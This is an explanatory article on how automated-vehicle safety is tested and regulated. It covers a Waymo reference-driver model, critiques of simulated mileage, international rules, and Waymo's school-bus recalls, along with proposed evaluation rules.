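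Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), four of them at Waymo and three at Delft University of Technology, explain how the model works in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. The model estimates another car's distance and speed from the car's apparent size and how quickly that size grows, but it can't detect growth below a threshold. It then generates many paths that the other car might take. At first it treats paths that follow the traffic rules as more likely, but it stops doing so once the other driver breaks a rule.

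The model keeps to its plan while events match its predictions. When they don't, "surprise" builds up until it reaches a threshold, which triggers a search for a new plan among a limited number of options. In one simulated drive, the model took 0.6 seconds to detect that the car ahead had begun braking, another 0.6 to make a new plan, and 0.2 to move its foot to the brake, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

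Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two situations: a car ahead braking suddenly, and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested the model on an intersection conflict without changing the parameters. The oncoming car crossed at a steep, medium or shallow angle, and 21 or 22 people had faced each version in a driving simulator. Like most of them, the model usually avoided a crash in the steep and shallow versions and crashed in the medium one. Its timing was less accurate, and in the shallow version it typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

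With such a model as the pass mark, whether a car passes depends partly on how many plans the model can consider. In the medium version, the model crashed in 82.3% of trials, so an automated car that crashed in 70% of them would count as better than the reference driver. When the researchers let the model consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate fell to 51.6%, and the same car would count as worse. They limited the number of plans on purpose, because people can't consider many options in a split second, but someone still has to choose the limit.

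The human data also have limits. In the two situations with detailed comparisons, the data came from people in driving simulators, and the oncoming or turning car in the model's tests didn't react to the model. The parameters reproduce how ordinary participants drove. Waymo calls this standard "careful and competent", but the experiment didn't establish that it is. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so other researchers can change these choices and test the effect.

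### What happens before the conflict

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14.

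If the model is right, the difference matters a lot, because an impact at 14 miles per hour has more than five times the energy of one at 6. But the comparison assumes that both drivers start in the same situation. A person who had seen children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars might have slowed down earlier, and someone driving at 10 miles per hour could not have hit her at 14. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating how the car was meant to behave near schools, including how fast it was meant to drive.

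*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) draws the same distinction between avoiding a conflict and responding to one. It compares the Waymo Driver with NIEON in reconstructions of real fatal collisions and covers only responses to conflicts. Waymo says ReD can also model drivers who anticipate danger and stay out of conflicts. However, all three situations in the paper by Schumann and colleagues begin with another driver suddenly causing a conflict, so they provide little evidence for that ability.

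### Sifakis's objection to simulated mileage

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award, rejects a simpler kind of evidence, American companies' claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), an interview published in October by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he calls this a false claim from a technical point of view.

Such figures understandably appeal to companies. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that pace, 10 billion miles would take almost a century. If simulated miles counted the same as real ones, the 3/n rule would put the accident rate below one in 3.3 billion miles.

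Sifakis says companies must state the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration behind their mileage, and must tie simulated miles to real driving. They also need a coverage criterion, which is a way to show that their tests include every kind of dangerous situation. For ordinary software, engineers can measure the share of a program's instructions or branches that their tests have run. Sifakis says nobody has an equivalent for automated vehicles, and that without one there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe.

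Li and colleagues argue that a coverage criterion would have to include both the road (its layout and the initial positions of traffic) and how everyone then moves. Any car that completes a manoeuvre from its starting point would also have to complete it from any point along the way, a requirement that most of the systems they tested did not meet. A pass may prove very little. If a car drives through a green light without changing speed, the test can't distinguish a careful driver from one that ignores traffic lights.

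The first two conditions are hard to argue with. Ten billion simulated miles on dry, empty motorways would not show how a policy handles a pedestrian in low sun, and more miles would not correct simulated brakes that are too strong. The third goes too far if it means that no claim about safety is possible without full coverage. Streetsblog USA cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. A result like that can support the claim that the cars crash less often in the places where they drive, even if nobody has listed every danger they might meet, but it can't support the claim that no serious fault remains.

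Sifakis has a professional interest in robotaxis. Since June 2026 he has been chief scientific adviser to the AI innovation centre of Caocao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to have 100,000 robotaxis by 2030. He also prefers China's approach of writing rules and checking compliance to the American reliance on companies' own figures.

### What regulators ask of simulation

In June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted two regulations on automated driving systems. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles also includes a credibility assessment for simulation. Under both the UN and EU rules, then, the simulator must be assessed too, and matched results like those in the track example are one natural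 way to do it.

Neither UN text relies mainly on a pass mark. One of them, a proposed global technical regulation summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires virtual, track and real-world testing, a safety management system, and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. The manufacturer must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system can drive safely. GlobalAutoRegs reports that when the drafts came before the forum in March, the Japanese co-chair of the working group explained that they rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests.

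This flexibility is sensible while nobody agrees on a list of tests, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of the people who assess the safety case. Two manufacturers could report the same simulated failure rate from very different sets of trials. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed both regulations but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

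China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Huang (2026), in *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard*, it covers Level 3 systems, which can ask a human to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human driver within set limits.

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving yet. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary evaluation programme (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A month later, it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first such standards (Hunton, *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*, 2026).

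NHTSA's latest proposal for automated vehicles, from October, covers their lights. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) also lists a workshop on automated driving for 1 and 2 December. American developers therefore still decide for themselves which simulated trials to run and what failure rate is low enough.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

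American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and along its whole left side.

Waymo explained the cause of this kind of behaviour in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

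Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but with earlier software. This illustrates why Sifakis wants the vehicle's configuration stated alongside its mileage.

**Which safety function would have detected this behaviour?** Waymo reported no collisions from driving past stopped school buses, so a function that counts only collisions would have missed it. CARLA's list of infractions has no rule for stopped school buses, so a car that drove round one and reached its destination without touching anything would probably score 100. A reference driver for collision avoidance wouldn't help much, because there was no collision to compare.

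The evaluator needs a separate rule. One way is to draw a zone around the bus, covering the road beside it and the area in front where children cross, and to require in temporal logic:

G (signals on → car outside the zone)

Cars already in the zone when the signals start would be exempt. The margin is the car's smallest distance from the zone while the signals are on, and it turns negative when the car enters. The rule flags both a car that never stops and one that stops and then drives on. It also flags the Atlanta drive, which a rule written only for cars on the same road as the bus could miss.

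To catch this failure, a trial has to last until the stop arm folds back, because some of these cars stopped correctly at first. NAVSIM's four-second plans are too short for that, and nuPlan's 15-second drives may also be. The trial should then continue for a few more seconds to check that the car sets off again.

Ordinary variations of this trial might still have missed the fault. Waymo knows of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, a period of about seven weeks. Its chief safety officer said in January that its cars pass safely through thousands of school bus encounters a week. Assuming 2,000 a week, there was one citation for roughly every 1,200 encounters. At that rate, it would take about 3,500 random encounters for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. The true failure rate was probably higher, since police don't cite every violation and many encounters involve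 a bus that isn't loading.

In a better trial, the two rules would conflict. The car would have to wait for a loading bus while a second bus or a fire engine comes up behind it, or while the loading bus looks ready to pull out. A tester could have devised this trial without knowing about the fault, by listing the rules that might conflict. Sifakis estimates that driving involves about 15 kinds of manoeuvre, and says that testers must check them in combination as well as one by one. Fifteen manoeuvres make 105 pairs, which is a manageable number to stage, but they also make 455 groups of three, and each group can occur on many kinds of road.

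Testers would have to repeat these trials for every release. The feature that made cars move out of the way had caused no trouble until engineers changed another part of the software. Running the old and new releases through the same trials would have shown which drives became unsafe.

### After the fix

Waymo installed a software fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It told NHTSA that the fix followed "successful validation" but did not describe the tests. In December it issued a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

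A later case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a loading school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent a query to a human remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting.

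A simulator that contains only the driving policy can't reproduce this failure. The staged trial also needs a simulated assistant that is sometimes wrong and other drivers who break the law. Testers could give the car a wrong answer on purpose and see whether it follows that answer even when its own cameras show the flashing lights. The safety function wouldn't need to change, since the zone rule applies whoever made the mistake.

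In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it. A better measure would be the number of times Waymo's cars entered the zone divided by the number of loading buses they met. Waymo could calculate this rate from its logs for both simulated and real encounters, and comparing the two would show how well its simulator predicts this failure.
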